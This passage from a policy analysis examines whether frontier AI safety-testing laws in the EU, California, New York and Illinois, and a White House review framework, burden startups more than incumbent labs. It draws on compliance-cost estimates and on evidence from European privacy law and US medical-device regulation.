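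That share is probably too low for a startup. The estimate counts five extra staff but assumes that the company already has a red team. The Future Society also assumed that every developer has a yearly wage bill of €41 million, which it derived from OpenAI's accounts. For the smallest model, that wage bill is two-thirds of the total investment. With a wage bill of €5 million instead (an invented but more startup-like figure), compliance would take a little over 3% of the total. That would still be manageable, but it excludes the cost of building a red team.

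*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats larger cost estimates for the AI Act, of up to €400,000 per system and up to 17% on top of development costs. Both estimates are for the Act in general, not for dangerous-capability tests.

Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, used an unusual method to estimate the cost of complying with New York's RAISE Act. Rinehart asked leading language models to read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At an assumed $150 an hour, the first year would cost between $160,000 and $420,000. Rinehart had earlier tried the method on other rules in AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?*, asking chatbots to act as compliance officers.

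Rinehart opposed the bill, but a bigger problem with the estimate is that it came from a language model rather than from people who have run compliance departments, and nobody can check it against a company's accounts. Rinehart treats the wide range as a sign that the costs are unpredictable, but it could equally be a sign that chatbots are poor at estimating them. The bill has also changed. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the stricter duties now depend on a developer's revenue, so they no longer apply to many small companies.

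The cost of complying with California's SB 53 is even harder to estimate, because the California Legislature's fiscal analysis covers the state's own expenses, such as enforcing whistleblower protections. Anthropic's remark that the law largely matched its existing practice suggests that the extra cost may be small for a developer that already publishes system cards. A company starting from nothing would have to develop the practices as well as describe them.

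### What 23 European organisations expected

For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI in Europe, each with between five and about 4,000 staff. The sample included Mistral, which builds frontier models, and the defence company Helsing, but most of the fields it covered, such as healthcare, finance, farming and legal services, have little to do with frontier models.

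AI providers expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, along with 10–20% of the founders' or managers' time. Kilian and colleagues considered this a significant burden for a startup with fewer than 20 employees. A medical technology company put the cost of certification at more than €200,000, and legal technology companies reported annual costs of €200,000 to €300,000.

The managers' time may matter more than the money. In a six-person company, a founder who spends one day a week on standards has one day less for hiring, selling or fixing the product. Most of the organisations also thought the August 2026 deadline then in force was impractical, since meeting a single standard typically takes 12 months even with outside help. Some healthcare companies were more confident because they already had systems for complying with medical-device law. Experience with one set of rules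 evidently makes the next one easier to comply with, which also favours incumbents.

The study is weak evidence about frontier testing. It concerns the standards JTC 21 is writing for high-risk systems. Most of them did not yet exist, so the interviewees were largely forecasting, whereas privacy and medical-device rules have been in force long enough for researchers to measure their effects. Kilian and colleagues do not report how many companies gave each figure, or what Mistral expected to pay. Companies that dislike a rule also have a reason to give a high estimate of its cost. Kilian runs CertifAI, which tests AI systems, and Ebel works there too. Jäck works for the policy institute of General Catalyst, a venture capital firm. The figures could still be right, but nobody involved in the study had much to gain from a low estimate.

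### The same bill in two companies

A simple formula shows why size matters. Let F be the yearly cost of a testing pipeline that does not depend on how many models a company releases, such as a secure facility, a core team and the tests themselves. Let v be the extra cost of assessing each model, n the number of models released in a year and R the company's yearly revenue. The burden is the share of revenue that testing takes up:

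burden = (F + nv) / R

As a hypothetical example, suppose that the fixed cost F is $3 million and the cost per model v is $1 million. A large lab that releases six models and earns $20 billion pays $9 million, or 0.045% of its revenue. A startup that releases one model and earns $20 million pays $4 million, or 20% of its revenue. The startup pays less than half as much as the lab, but its share of revenue spent on testing is more than 400 times as large.

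Even if the lab did far more testing than the startup and spent $80 million a year, its burden would still be only 0.4%.

A policy's effect also depends on which part of the cost it reduces. If the startup could use somebody else's pipeline for free, F would fall to zero and its burden to 5%. If regulators instead halved the work on each model, the burden would fall only to 17.5%. Sharing tests mainly lowers F, and simpler reporting mainly lowers v.

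Revenue can be a misleading measure for a young company. A startup with no sales has an infinite burden by this formula, even if investors have given it a billion dollars. Yearly spending is a better denominator for such a company. If the startup spends $200 million a year, $4 million of testing is 2% of its spending, which is unwelcome but unlikely to put it out of business.

The formula also leaves out delay. At $200 million a year, the startup spends almost $17 million a month. If it has to wait a month for an outside evaluator before releasing its only model, the wait may cost more than all the tests. Some of that money still buys useful work on the next model, so the loss is less than $17 million, but sales start a month later and a competitor may release first. A lab with five other models on the market can wait more easily. Outside testers told Axios that they often have too little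 time and too little access to models, and a startup would compete with the large labs for their attention.

### When a costly rule pays

An incumbent might welcome a testing rule that raises smaller competitors' costs more than its own. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman, sets out the theory. A company that sells below cost to drive out competitors loses money immediately and may never earn it back. Raising competitors' costs can be profitable immediately, even if they all stay in business, because they then sell less or charge more, and the incumbent can raise its own price or win some of their customers.

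The rule usually raises the incumbent's costs as well. In Salop and Scheffman's model of a dominant company facing many small competitors, the dominant company gains if the rule lets it raise its price, at its existing level of sales, by more than its average cost rises. The lab in the example would pay $9 million on sales of $20 billion, so a price rise of 0.045%, the same as its burden, would cover the cost. An incumbent with a smaller burden needs a smaller price rise to profit from the rule.

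Only the costs that a testing law adds should be weighed against its benefits. If a lab would run the same tests without the law, as most incumbents already do, the law adds almost nothing to its costs, and even a tiny benefit would outweigh them.

This gain may not appear, however. Testing costs do not grow with each additional customer, so a startup that stays in the market has no direct reason to charge more per query. The rule raises prices mainly if it keeps companies out or makes them leave, and losing one small company may not raise them while Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and several Chinese developers still compete. If the startup closes and the large lab wins all its customers, the lab gains $10 million at a profit of 50 cents per dollar of sales. It would pay almost as much, $9 million, if all its testing were new. In that case, if half the customers went to Google instead, the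 lab would gain only $5 million and lose money on the rule.

When there are several incumbents, each also has a reason to leave the lobbying to the others, because any benefit from weaker competition goes to all of them, including one that publicly opposed the rule.

The theory therefore suggests a possible motive, which is stronger for rules that copy what incumbents already do. But an incumbent that sincerely feared an accident at a careless competitor would support many of the same rules. And the lobbying on the EU's Code described earlier was mostly for lighter duties.

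### Testing next to training

The main argument against the claim that testing blocks entry is that training costs far more. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations at about $100 million. *SB 53 FAQs* estimates that training a model large enough to fall under California's law costs in the high tens of millions of dollars, and notes that early-stage startups already cannot afford this. The hypothetical $4 million testing bill would be 4% of the cost of a $100 million training run. Running nine automated benchmarks eight times each would cost $36,000 in total, or less than 0.04%.

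Training is also getting more expensive at the frontier. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of the final training run has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and would pass $1 billion for the largest models by 2027. The estimates count only hardware and energy for that run, not failed experiments. Unless testing costs grow as quickly, they will take up a shrinking share of a frontier developer's budget. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, treats the high cost of training as an advantage for regulators, because it means they have fewer models to check.

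This argument is a good defence of laws that apply only to companies able to pay for such training runs, because it shows that the price of testing is unlikely to be what stops a new company from training a frontier model from scratch. It is weaker for companies that enter more cheaply. If a startup spent $2 million (another invented figure) adapting an open-weight model, the $4 million testing programme would cost twice as much as the adaptation. Whether the startup would have to pay for that testing depends on which developers and which changes to a model the rules cover.

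Catching up may also become cheaper while testing does not. *Certified Safe* notes that better training methods, alongside growth in computing power, have been improving models quickly. An entrant can use those methods to match an older frontier model for less than the incumbent paid, but they do not lower the price of an unpublished software flaw or a biologist's time. In some scientific fields, testing already costs more than training. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, testing a new model design on The Well, a collection of physics simulations, takes 80 training runs of 12 hours each. Those are small, specialised models, far from anything SB 53 covers.

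Investors pay for a training run because it may produce something to sell. The final tests come after much of that money has been spent, and a bad result can delay or prevent the sale. An established developer can then use its other income to pay for more safeguards and another round of tests. A startup with one model may first have to raise more money, just after telling investors that the model might be dangerous.

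## What standards did to small firms in other industries

The EU's duties on general-purpose AI models took effect only in August 2025, so there has been little time to see whether they discourage anyone from building such models. Interviews and cost estimates are a poor substitute for counting the companies that left a market or never entered it. Research on medical devices long had the same problem. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of the EU's device rules, notes that until recently the claim that regulatory delay reduces innovation there rested largely on companies' own reports. But economists do have good records of what happened to apps and website suppliers after Europe's privacy law, and to American medical devices over several decades.

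### Apps after Europe's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It gave EU residents rights over their personal data and required app developers to get users' consent and keep the data secure. The law applies wherever a developer is based, and a serious breach can cost 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps left the store each quarter before GDPR took effect, and around 600,000 left in the quarter when it did. The apps that left around that time made up only about 3% of usage.

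The fall in new apps probably mattered more. The researchers often found an app only months after its launch, so their counts of recent launches were always too low. They corrected for this by comparing groups of apps at the same age, and found that launches fell by 47.2% after the law. Separate data showed that launches on Apple's store also fell by about half, so the decline was not limited to Google's store.

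The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as launches overall, which suggests that developers could not reliably tell in advance which apps would succeed. The loss to consumers is much less certain than the number of missing apps. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps if success is completely unpredictable, but 17.5% if developers can predict it even slightly (a correlation of 0.12 between expected and actual quality).

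The study's main weakness is that it has no control group. In the year after the law, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did 37.7% to 50% of apps from developers in Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan. Janßen and colleagues conclude that the law affected developers everywhere, but something else could have been driving apps out worldwide. The timing of the exits supports their conclusion, as does the fact that apps asking for sensitive permissions were almost twice as likely to leave within a quarter. The drop in launches is harder to attribute to the law because it began months earlier. Developers may have been anticipating the law, or the market may have been becoming saturated.

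The researchers also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey did not reach developers who had quit. Among those who relied on advertising, 38% reported lower revenue, because the GDPR also restricted how they could use people's data. Safety-testing requirements add costs but do not normally take away a source of income, so part of the GDPR's effect has no counterpart in AI testing.

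Nor does a third fewer apps mean a third fewer developers. One company can own dozens of apps and drop the least profitable.

### Suppliers that lost their customers

A small company can also lose business because its customers worry about the rules. Most large websites use outside suppliers for jobs such as advertising and audience measurement, and these suppliers often handle visitors' data. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) recorded which suppliers more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after the GDPR took effect. Within a week, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. The market also became more concentrated, so the cuts must have fallen disproportionately on smaller suppliers.

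Website owners cannot easily check whether a supplier obeys the law, and may feel safer with a well-known one. A small supplier could therefore comply fully and still lose the contract.

Janßen and colleagues note in their review of the research that the overall fall in supplier use was temporary. Some websites may have removed suppliers in a hurry and restored them once they understood the law better. But even a temporary loss of customers could be enough to close a supplier with only a few months' cash.

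### The first device and the next one

Medical devices are a closer match for frontier AI, because their makers must produce evidence of safety that a regulator then has to interpret. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews high-risk devices, such as pacemakers, before anyone can sell them. In *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, Stern (2014) examined 847 approved high-risk devices that companies had submitted between 1977 and 2007. The FDA gives each kind of device a product code, and Stern compared the first device in each code with the first one submitted after that device's approval. The first devices spent 7.2 months (34%) longer under review. Stern's rough estimate is that a delay that long adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a device to market.

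New drugs showed the opposite pattern, with a slight advantage for early entrants. A drug company knows roughly what the FDA expects, usually three phases of randomised trials. Devices range from heart valves to breast implants, and the FDA accepts many kinds of study for them, so the maker of a new kind of device may not learn what evidence it needs until after it applies.

Another possible explanation is that reviewers need time to understand unfamiliar technology. Stern tested this on heart devices by grouping product codes that served the same function. The FDA approved its first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984. Some later designs received new codes, and the first device in each new code still tended to face a longer review, although the agency knew the basic technology well. Being first in a code added 5.3 to 7.2 months to the review, even after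 Stern accounted for whether the device was the first with its function. The novelty of the function had no statistically significant effect, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a delay of several months.

Stern then looked at what happened after the FDA published guidance on what an application should contain and how reviewers would judge it. The four documents covered nine product codes for heart and blood-vessel devices.

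| Device | Guidance published | Average review before | Average review after | Applications studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-coated stents | March 2008 | 15.4 months | 8.8 months | 9 |
| Other stents | April 2010 | 13.5 months | 8.0 months | 42 |
| Heart valves | January 2010 | 11.8 months | 9.0 months | 6 |
| Catheters that destroy small areas of heart tissue | August 2008 | 14.3 months | 9.4 months | 7 |

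Reviews might have sped up anyway as the FDA gained experience, so Stern also matched each application with two similar ones for devices that never received guidance. In that comparison, the estimated reduction in review time was 6.1 months, or 41%.

The result is encouraging but fragile, because only 15 of the 64 applications came after the guidance and the FDA chose which devices to write guidance for. Stern's main data stop at applications from 2007, because a sample of newer ones would include only those approved quickly. All four guidance documents came out after 2007, so the 64 applications may be missing slow ones from the later years, which would exaggerate the improvement. The published article, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), still concludes that guidelines shorten reviews.

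Small companies were also less likely to be pioneers. Among makers of heart devices, small independent firms made up 7% to 17% of pioneers and 14% to 23% of followers, depending on the definition. The differences are at best borderline statistically significant. Small firms may avoid going first because they can't afford the delay, or they may have less money for ambitious research.

In frontier AI the pioneers are usually incumbents. If the pattern held, OpenAI and Anthropic would have the burden of finding out what a regulator accepts, and entrants would benefit once the regulator wrote it down. This supports the view that clear standards help newcomers. But Stern's finding about product codes suggests that an entrant whose tests don't fit the regulator's usual format could be delayed as pioneers are, even if its model is technically ordinary.

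The FDA issued its guidance on drug-coated stents six years after the first application, when it had already received five applications and approved four. The agency had presumably learned from those companies' evidence. A rule can therefore be based largely on the pioneers' methods and still save later companies time. Stern's data include only approved devices, so they can't show whether the guidance also deterred companies that would have tested their devices differently.

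### When the regulator asked for less

The FDA sometimes moves a type of device into a lower risk class, which lets researchers test more directly whether demanding rules keep companies out. A Class III device generally needs clinical evidence and full approval before sale. The maker of a Class II device usually has to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In a survey of 204 mostly young companies, the Class III route cost an average of $75 million and the Class II route $24 million.

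*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compared 12 types of device that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative with similar types that it didn't move. The number of companies submitting their first ever device rose by 600%, but the starting rate was about one new company per device type every ten years, so the increase was only roughly six more per type per decade.

Companies with little experience of the FDA responded most. Submissions rose by about 850% among the least experienced quarter of firms and by about 50% among the most experienced. Experience and size were uncorrelated in Rogers's data, so experience was not simply a proxy for size. Rogers also checked whether the new companies were subsidiaries of established ones. In a sample of 20 new makers of spinal implants, only one was.

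This is useful evidence on entry, but the move to Class II removed expensive trials and shortened delays at the same time, so Rogers cannot say how much a clearer written standard would have achieved alone. With only 12 device types, a few unusual ones could also skew the averages.

Lighter testing may reduce safety. Rogers found no consistent rise in serious harm after the move to Class II, but the preferred comparison suggests that hospitalisations increased. The results were better for older types of device, whose faults engineers already understood. Rogers estimates that the move makes devices less safe until a type has been around for about 30 years. General-purpose AI models are far younger, and developers are still discovering how they fail.

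Rogers also studied devices that moved from Class II to Class I, which has minimal requirements, and found that serious injuries fell. Rogers's explanation is that manufacturers took more care because losing the legal defence that came with FDA clearance made it easier for injured patients to sue them. The improvement was greater among large companies. A small company has less to lose in court because it can go bankrupt before paying the full damages. Replacing tests with liability would therefore work worst for small developers, which most need relief from the cost of testing.

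### Which companies spend the most on compliance

American payroll data do not fit the burden formula in the previous section, which implies that a fixed cost weighs most heavily on the smallest company. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) combined records of the jobs at individual workplaces with descriptions of each job's tasks to estimate how much of a company's wage bill is spent on complying with government rules. The average was between 1.34% and 3.33% for 2002 to 2014.

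Medium-sized companies spent the largest share. In the version published in the *Review of Financial Studies*, Trebbi and Zhang report that the share at companies with around 500 employees was about 47% higher than at the smallest companies and 18% higher than at the largest, so the largest companies spent a share about 25% higher than the smallest did.

The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* lists three likely causes: fixed costs, rules that vary with a company's size, and uneven enforcement. A very small company may be exempt from a rule or rarely see an inspector. As it grows, more rules apply and officials watch it more closely. Beyond a certain size, fixed costs become less of a burden.

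The study measures wages, so it leaves out what companies pay outside lawyers and consultants. The Cato Institute's summary of the research cites surveys in which outside advisers account for only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing. A startup without its own lawyer probably relies on outsiders more than those averages suggest, so the study may understate the burden on the smallest firms. The study also cannot count people whom the rules deterred from starting a company, so that effect doesn't appear in its measure of small firms' compliance costs.

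### How far the results apply to frontier AI

Of these studies, the app study applies least well to frontier AI. Launching an app costs little, hundreds of thousands of new ones appeared every quarter, and the GDPR applied to hobbyists as well as to Google. Only a few companies try to build frontier models, and the cost of training already keeps most others out. The app data don't imply that frontier testing laws would halve the number of entrants. The study's finding about unpredictability is still relevant, though. If nobody can tell which entrant will succeed, a rule that discourages a few may remove a future competitor to the incumbents, and in a market this small even one could matter.

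The study of website suppliers is more relevant to developers that sell to other businesses. A bank choosing a model may know as little about dangerous-capability tests as a website owner knows about a supplier's data handling. If buyers prefer names they know, small developers could lose sales under a testing regime even where it exempts them. But large buyers of AI can run trials and ask for documents, and the study covers only the reaction to one privacy law.

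Payroll data from the whole American economy cannot show what a dangerous-capability test costs. The 500-employee threshold is also not meaningful for AI, because a company with 300 staff may train a very capable model while one with 5,000 may only build products on other companies' models. The general pattern is still plausible for laws aimed at the largest developers, and would mean that the heaviest burden falls on a company that has just become large enough for the full duties.

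Stern's finding about guidance applies best to AI, although the number of months does not. AI developers and regulators face the same uncertainty about what counts as good evidence, as the differences between Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds show. Neither the EU's Code nor California's SB 53 makes a developer wait for official approval before release, so guidance would mainly save the cost of preparing the wrong tests or repeating tests. It would also save waiting time under a system like the one Hassabis proposed, in which a model has to pass tests before its developer can deploy it.

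Rogers's finding about experience also seems likely to apply, so size alone is a poor guide to who needs help with the rules. Thinking Machines Lab is small, but its founders came from OpenAI and may already know how a large lab runs these assessments. A much richer company entering from another industry may lack that knowledge.

Guidance is less useful when tests change quickly. Anthropic announced Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks after publishing its test results for Mythos 5.1. If regulators took six years to write guidance, as the FDA did for drug-coated stents, it would arrive many model generations too late. Guidance written early would draw on fewer cases, nearly all of them from incumbents. Broad principles like those Schuett and colleagues recommend would go out of date more slowly, but an entrant would still need to know how regulators will judge its elicitation.

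## Which developers the rules cover and which they exempt

Most startups don't have to run frontier tests, so they don't need guidance on them. The EU determines which developers its rules cover by the number of operations used to train a model. Three American states also consider revenue, and the White House uses a secret measure of a model's hacking ability. These criteria determine how much of the cost of testing falls on small companies.

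### The European line

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. Maldonado explains in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also impose the strictest duties on a model below the threshold if it judges the model to be as capable as the most advanced ones.

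The Act has no revenue test. At the price used earlier, about $100 million for 10^26 operations, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $10 million, so a company can reach the Act's threshold long before it has much revenue. The hypothetical $4 million testing bill would add 40% to the cost of that run.

Article 56 of the Act requires a code of practice's reporting commitments to reflect differences in size and capacity. Under the recitals of the Code of Practice, small and medium-sized companies, and those somewhat larger, should have simpler ways to comply, such as exemption from some reporting. Small signatories can also ask the AI Office for support. The EU generally counts a company as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million.

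Even with the relief, a twenty-person signatory with a systemic-risk model must still test it and assess all four compulsory risks. The Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a startup's maximum fine could equal several years' revenue.

Open-weight developers are separately exempt from some documentation duties if they use a free and open-source licence, but they lose this exemption once their model poses systemic risk. A developer whose next model crosses 10^25 operations therefore loses the exemption and takes on the safety duties at the same time.

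The rules are more lenient for companies that adapt another developer's model. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company generally becomes the legal provider of a modified model only if the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the company can't find out how much compute its training used, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations.

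### Three states with one definition

The American state laws set the compute threshold ten times higher and add a revenue test. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning by its developer. A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. A rich company therefore can't avoid the "large" category by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary, although a startup with a rich minority investor still counts as small.

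California requires only large developers to publish a safety framework and summarise their dangerous-capability assessments. It does not require smaller frontier developers to run dangerous-capability tests, but they must publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

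New York's original RAISE Act was broader in one respect because it covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output. Maldonado reports that amendments in March 2026 replaced this provision and a $100 million floor on computing costs with California's wording. Illinois adopted the same two thresholds in SB 315. A bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives also uses California's definition of a frontier model, and CSIS lists related bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

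AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) treats the three state laws as versions of one approach, built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, and endorses mandatory transparency as the right place to start. The laws differ mainly in what they require of large developers beyond publishing.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but frameworks and audits only from January 1, 2028 |
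| Smaller frontier developers | Basic facts about each model; incident reports | The same | The same |
| Large frontier developers | Framework and summaries of risk assessments | Also a disclosure statement every two years and a share of the state's costs | Also a yearly disclosure statement, a share of the state's costs and an independent audit |
| Exempt research | No special exemption | Academic research at accredited colleges in the state | No special exemption |

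The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect at the start of 2027. It allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the section on fines refers only to large developers. A smaller developer that failed to report an incident would be breaking the law without risking that penalty. Large developers pay for the state's supervision in "pro rata shares", but the bill does not specify how these are calculated. If the state divided the cost equally, a company with revenue of $510 million would pay as much as Google.

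The Illinois audits start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first becomes large, whichever is later. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that auditors check whether a developer meets the law's framework requirements but don't have to repeat the developer's tests. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have access to expertise in frontier safety, and bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other. A company that has just crossed the revenue threshold will have to compete with OpenAI for what may be very few qualified auditors.

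*白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, wants states to pass laws like these until they amount to a de facto standard, which Congress could then adopt for the whole country. OpenAI is an incumbent openly trying to influence the rules. A single definition would be simpler for entrants too, although any mistake in California's definition would then apply nationwide.

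### The White House's secret threshold

In an executive order on June 2, 2026, President Trump asked federal agencies to arrange voluntary testing of powerful models before release. According to 高, whether a model is covered depends on how well it does on classified benchmarks for attacking and defending computer systems. Developers of covered models give the government and selected partners up to 30 days' early access. The order rules out treating this as a compulsory licence.

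*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), a Wall Street Journal story, reports that the Trump administration's AI framework applies only to closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption for open models, citing three people familiar with the policy. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on August 3 that the framework was complete, and officials went through it with companies the next day.

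The three incumbents therefore carry most of the burden under this framework, the opposite of what critics of regulatory capture would expect. The framework's secrecy is more troubling for entrants. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that this knowledge favours the companies that have it, and notes that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. More than ten companies attended the August meeting, including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, but these are not small firms. The text was still not public on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

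The test questions have to stay secret, but the White House could publish the rest of the framework without revealing them. For now, a startup whose closed model is unusually good at hacking may not know whether the government expects to see it.

A developer may not feel free to refuse the review. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed whether the review was truly voluntary as an unanswered question. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping it would be risky, particularly if safety concerns emerged later. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University, quoted by 高, calls the arrangement "soft compliance" because a company can't really say no once the White House sees a threat to national security.

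### Four developers under the same rules

An incumbent such as Anthropic falls under all of these regimes and qualifies for none of the exemptions, because its newest models are closed, American and good at hacking, and its revenue is far above $500 million. However, it already has the testing pipeline.

It is harder to say whether the rules cover Mistral and Cohere. The White House framework leaves them out because neither is American. In Europe, a lab that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations must meet the full set of duties unless it can show that it is well behind the leaders. That argument would be awkward for a company that tells customers its model competes with OpenAI's.

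In the American states, a mid-sized lab's duties can change quickly. Suppose a lab has revenue of $400 million in 2026 and releases a model in 2027 that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. It has to publish only the basic facts. If its 2027 revenue reaches $550 million, it becomes a large developer on January 1, 2028. It needs a published framework immediately, and the Illinois audit requirement begins at the end of March.

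The rules usually exempt a startup that fine-tunes an open model. In the earlier example, a startup spent $2 million adapting a model and faced a $4 million testing bill, which the law would not make it pay. At the same price for computing, $2 million buys 2 × 10^24 operations. If the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the modification used one-fifteenth as many, well below the EU's one-third threshold. Under the California and New York definitions, a company becomes a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. The Illinois definition is less explicit about whose computing counts, but the startup would still be far too small for the heavier duties.

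If the original model took only 4 × 10^24 operations, the same $2 million would add half that many, and the startup would become a provider under EU law. It would have documentation and copyright duties, but with a total of 6 × 10^24 operations it would normally still be exempt from the safety tests.

The White House framework does not cover Chinese open-weight developers, because their models are open and foreign. The state laws do not exempt open models, since publishing weights counts as deploying a model, and New York's law applies to any frontier model that operates in the state. Alibaba has enough revenue to count as a large developer if it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. But a state attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a company with few American assets, and could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

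Efficient training may keep such a developer below the compute thresholds anyway. DeepSeek reports that its V3 model, released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. DeepSeek's later models may have used more compute.

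### How well the exemptions answer the complaint

In the American states, the exemptions resolve most of the complaint about burden. A startup that builds on someone else's model has no duties under the rules, and a small company that trains a frontier model must only publish a short web page and report incidents. By the time the full duties apply to a company, it can probably afford them. For a developer with revenue of $510 million, the hypothetical $4 million testing bill is 0.8% of revenue, and a bill five times as large would be about 4%. That could still hurt an AI company with large sales and larger losses, but it is far below the 20% that the startup in the original example would have paid.

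The European exemptions are weaker than California's. They help companies that adapt existing models, but a small company that trains its own can face every test on the list, with only a promise of simpler procedures. The argument that frontier rules harm new entrants is therefore stronger for the EU than for California.

The case will grow stronger if training keeps getting cheaper and the EU does not change its threshold. If the price of computing fell by 30% a year (an assumption for illustration), a $10 million run would cost $4.9 million after two years and $2.4 million after four. Many more companies could then cross 10^25, and their models would be further behind the frontier when they did. No model on the market had passed the higher threshold of 10^26 when the Biden administration adopted it in 2023, but Maldonado cites projections by Epoch AI of about 30 notable models above it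 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In the states, the revenue test will protect small developers from the heavier duties. The EU has no such test, although the Commission can change the EU threshold by a delegated act, without passing a new law.

California can't change its cutoff so easily. Its Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but can only make recommendations to the legislature. The statute requires the department to look for definitions that developers can apply before they start training and that outsiders can verify. Both criteria make sense for a company with one model and no legal department, but the White House framework meets neither. Ziosi and colleagues count the choice of which companies to cover among the most important decisions California still faces.

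A company near a compute threshold may not know which side it is on. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for counting operations, and found only two open sets of guidelines, one of them from the Frontier Model Forum, the incumbents' group. Developers could reasonably disagree about whether to count abandoned training runs, for instance, or the operations a larger model used to generate training data. The counting method matters little to the Forum's founders, whose best models exceed the thresholds on any count, but it could determine whether an entrant has to test.

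The sudden jump in duties at $500 million is a smaller problem than it looks for now, because few companies would turn down $20 million in sales to avoid writing a framework. But the jump is growing. Illinois is adding audits, and on November 18 Governor Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, compulsory outside oversight and an emergency power to shut down AI. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes the plan as a way to give the state more power over AI safety. If California attached those duties to the existing definition, one year of sales above $500 million would take a growing company from publishing a few facts to meeting binding standards under outside oversight.

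LawAI recommends tiered requirements, which would soften this, and more time would also help. The European companies that Kilian and colleagues interviewed typically needed 12 months to meet a single standard, so 90 days before the first audit requirement looks short. Giving a newly large developer a full year would reduce public safety somewhat during that year, but the incumbents, whose models are generally the most capable, would get no extra time.

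### Pressure on companies the law exempts

An exempt company may still have to test because its customers want it to. Peltz and Lawrence (2025), in *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, advise businesses outside the law that they may feel its effects through "vendor diligence and risk management expectations". For example, a bank choosing between two models could send both developers a questionnaire based on what large developers have to publish. Anthropic could attach a system card, but a startup without one might lose the contract, even though no law required it to write one.

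This is a forecast by lawyers who sell advice on such matters, not a count of lost sales. It is plausible because websites similarly dropped small suppliers after Europe's privacy law took effect. The cost will depend on what buyers ask for. A company that fine-tunes a well-known open model might satisfy them by passing on the original developer's test results, if the fine-tuning did not change the model's dangerous abilities much.

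Insurers could apply the same pressure. With no record of AI disasters to base prices on, an underwriter might charge more to developers that haven't passed an outside audit. California has also given audits some legal value. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, describes a new law, SB 813, that creates state-approved auditors. No developer has to hire one, but an audit will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability if somebody sues over harm from the AI. A large lab can easily afford an audit, but a startup that can't will look less careful in court, and possibly to its insurer, even though it has broken no rule.

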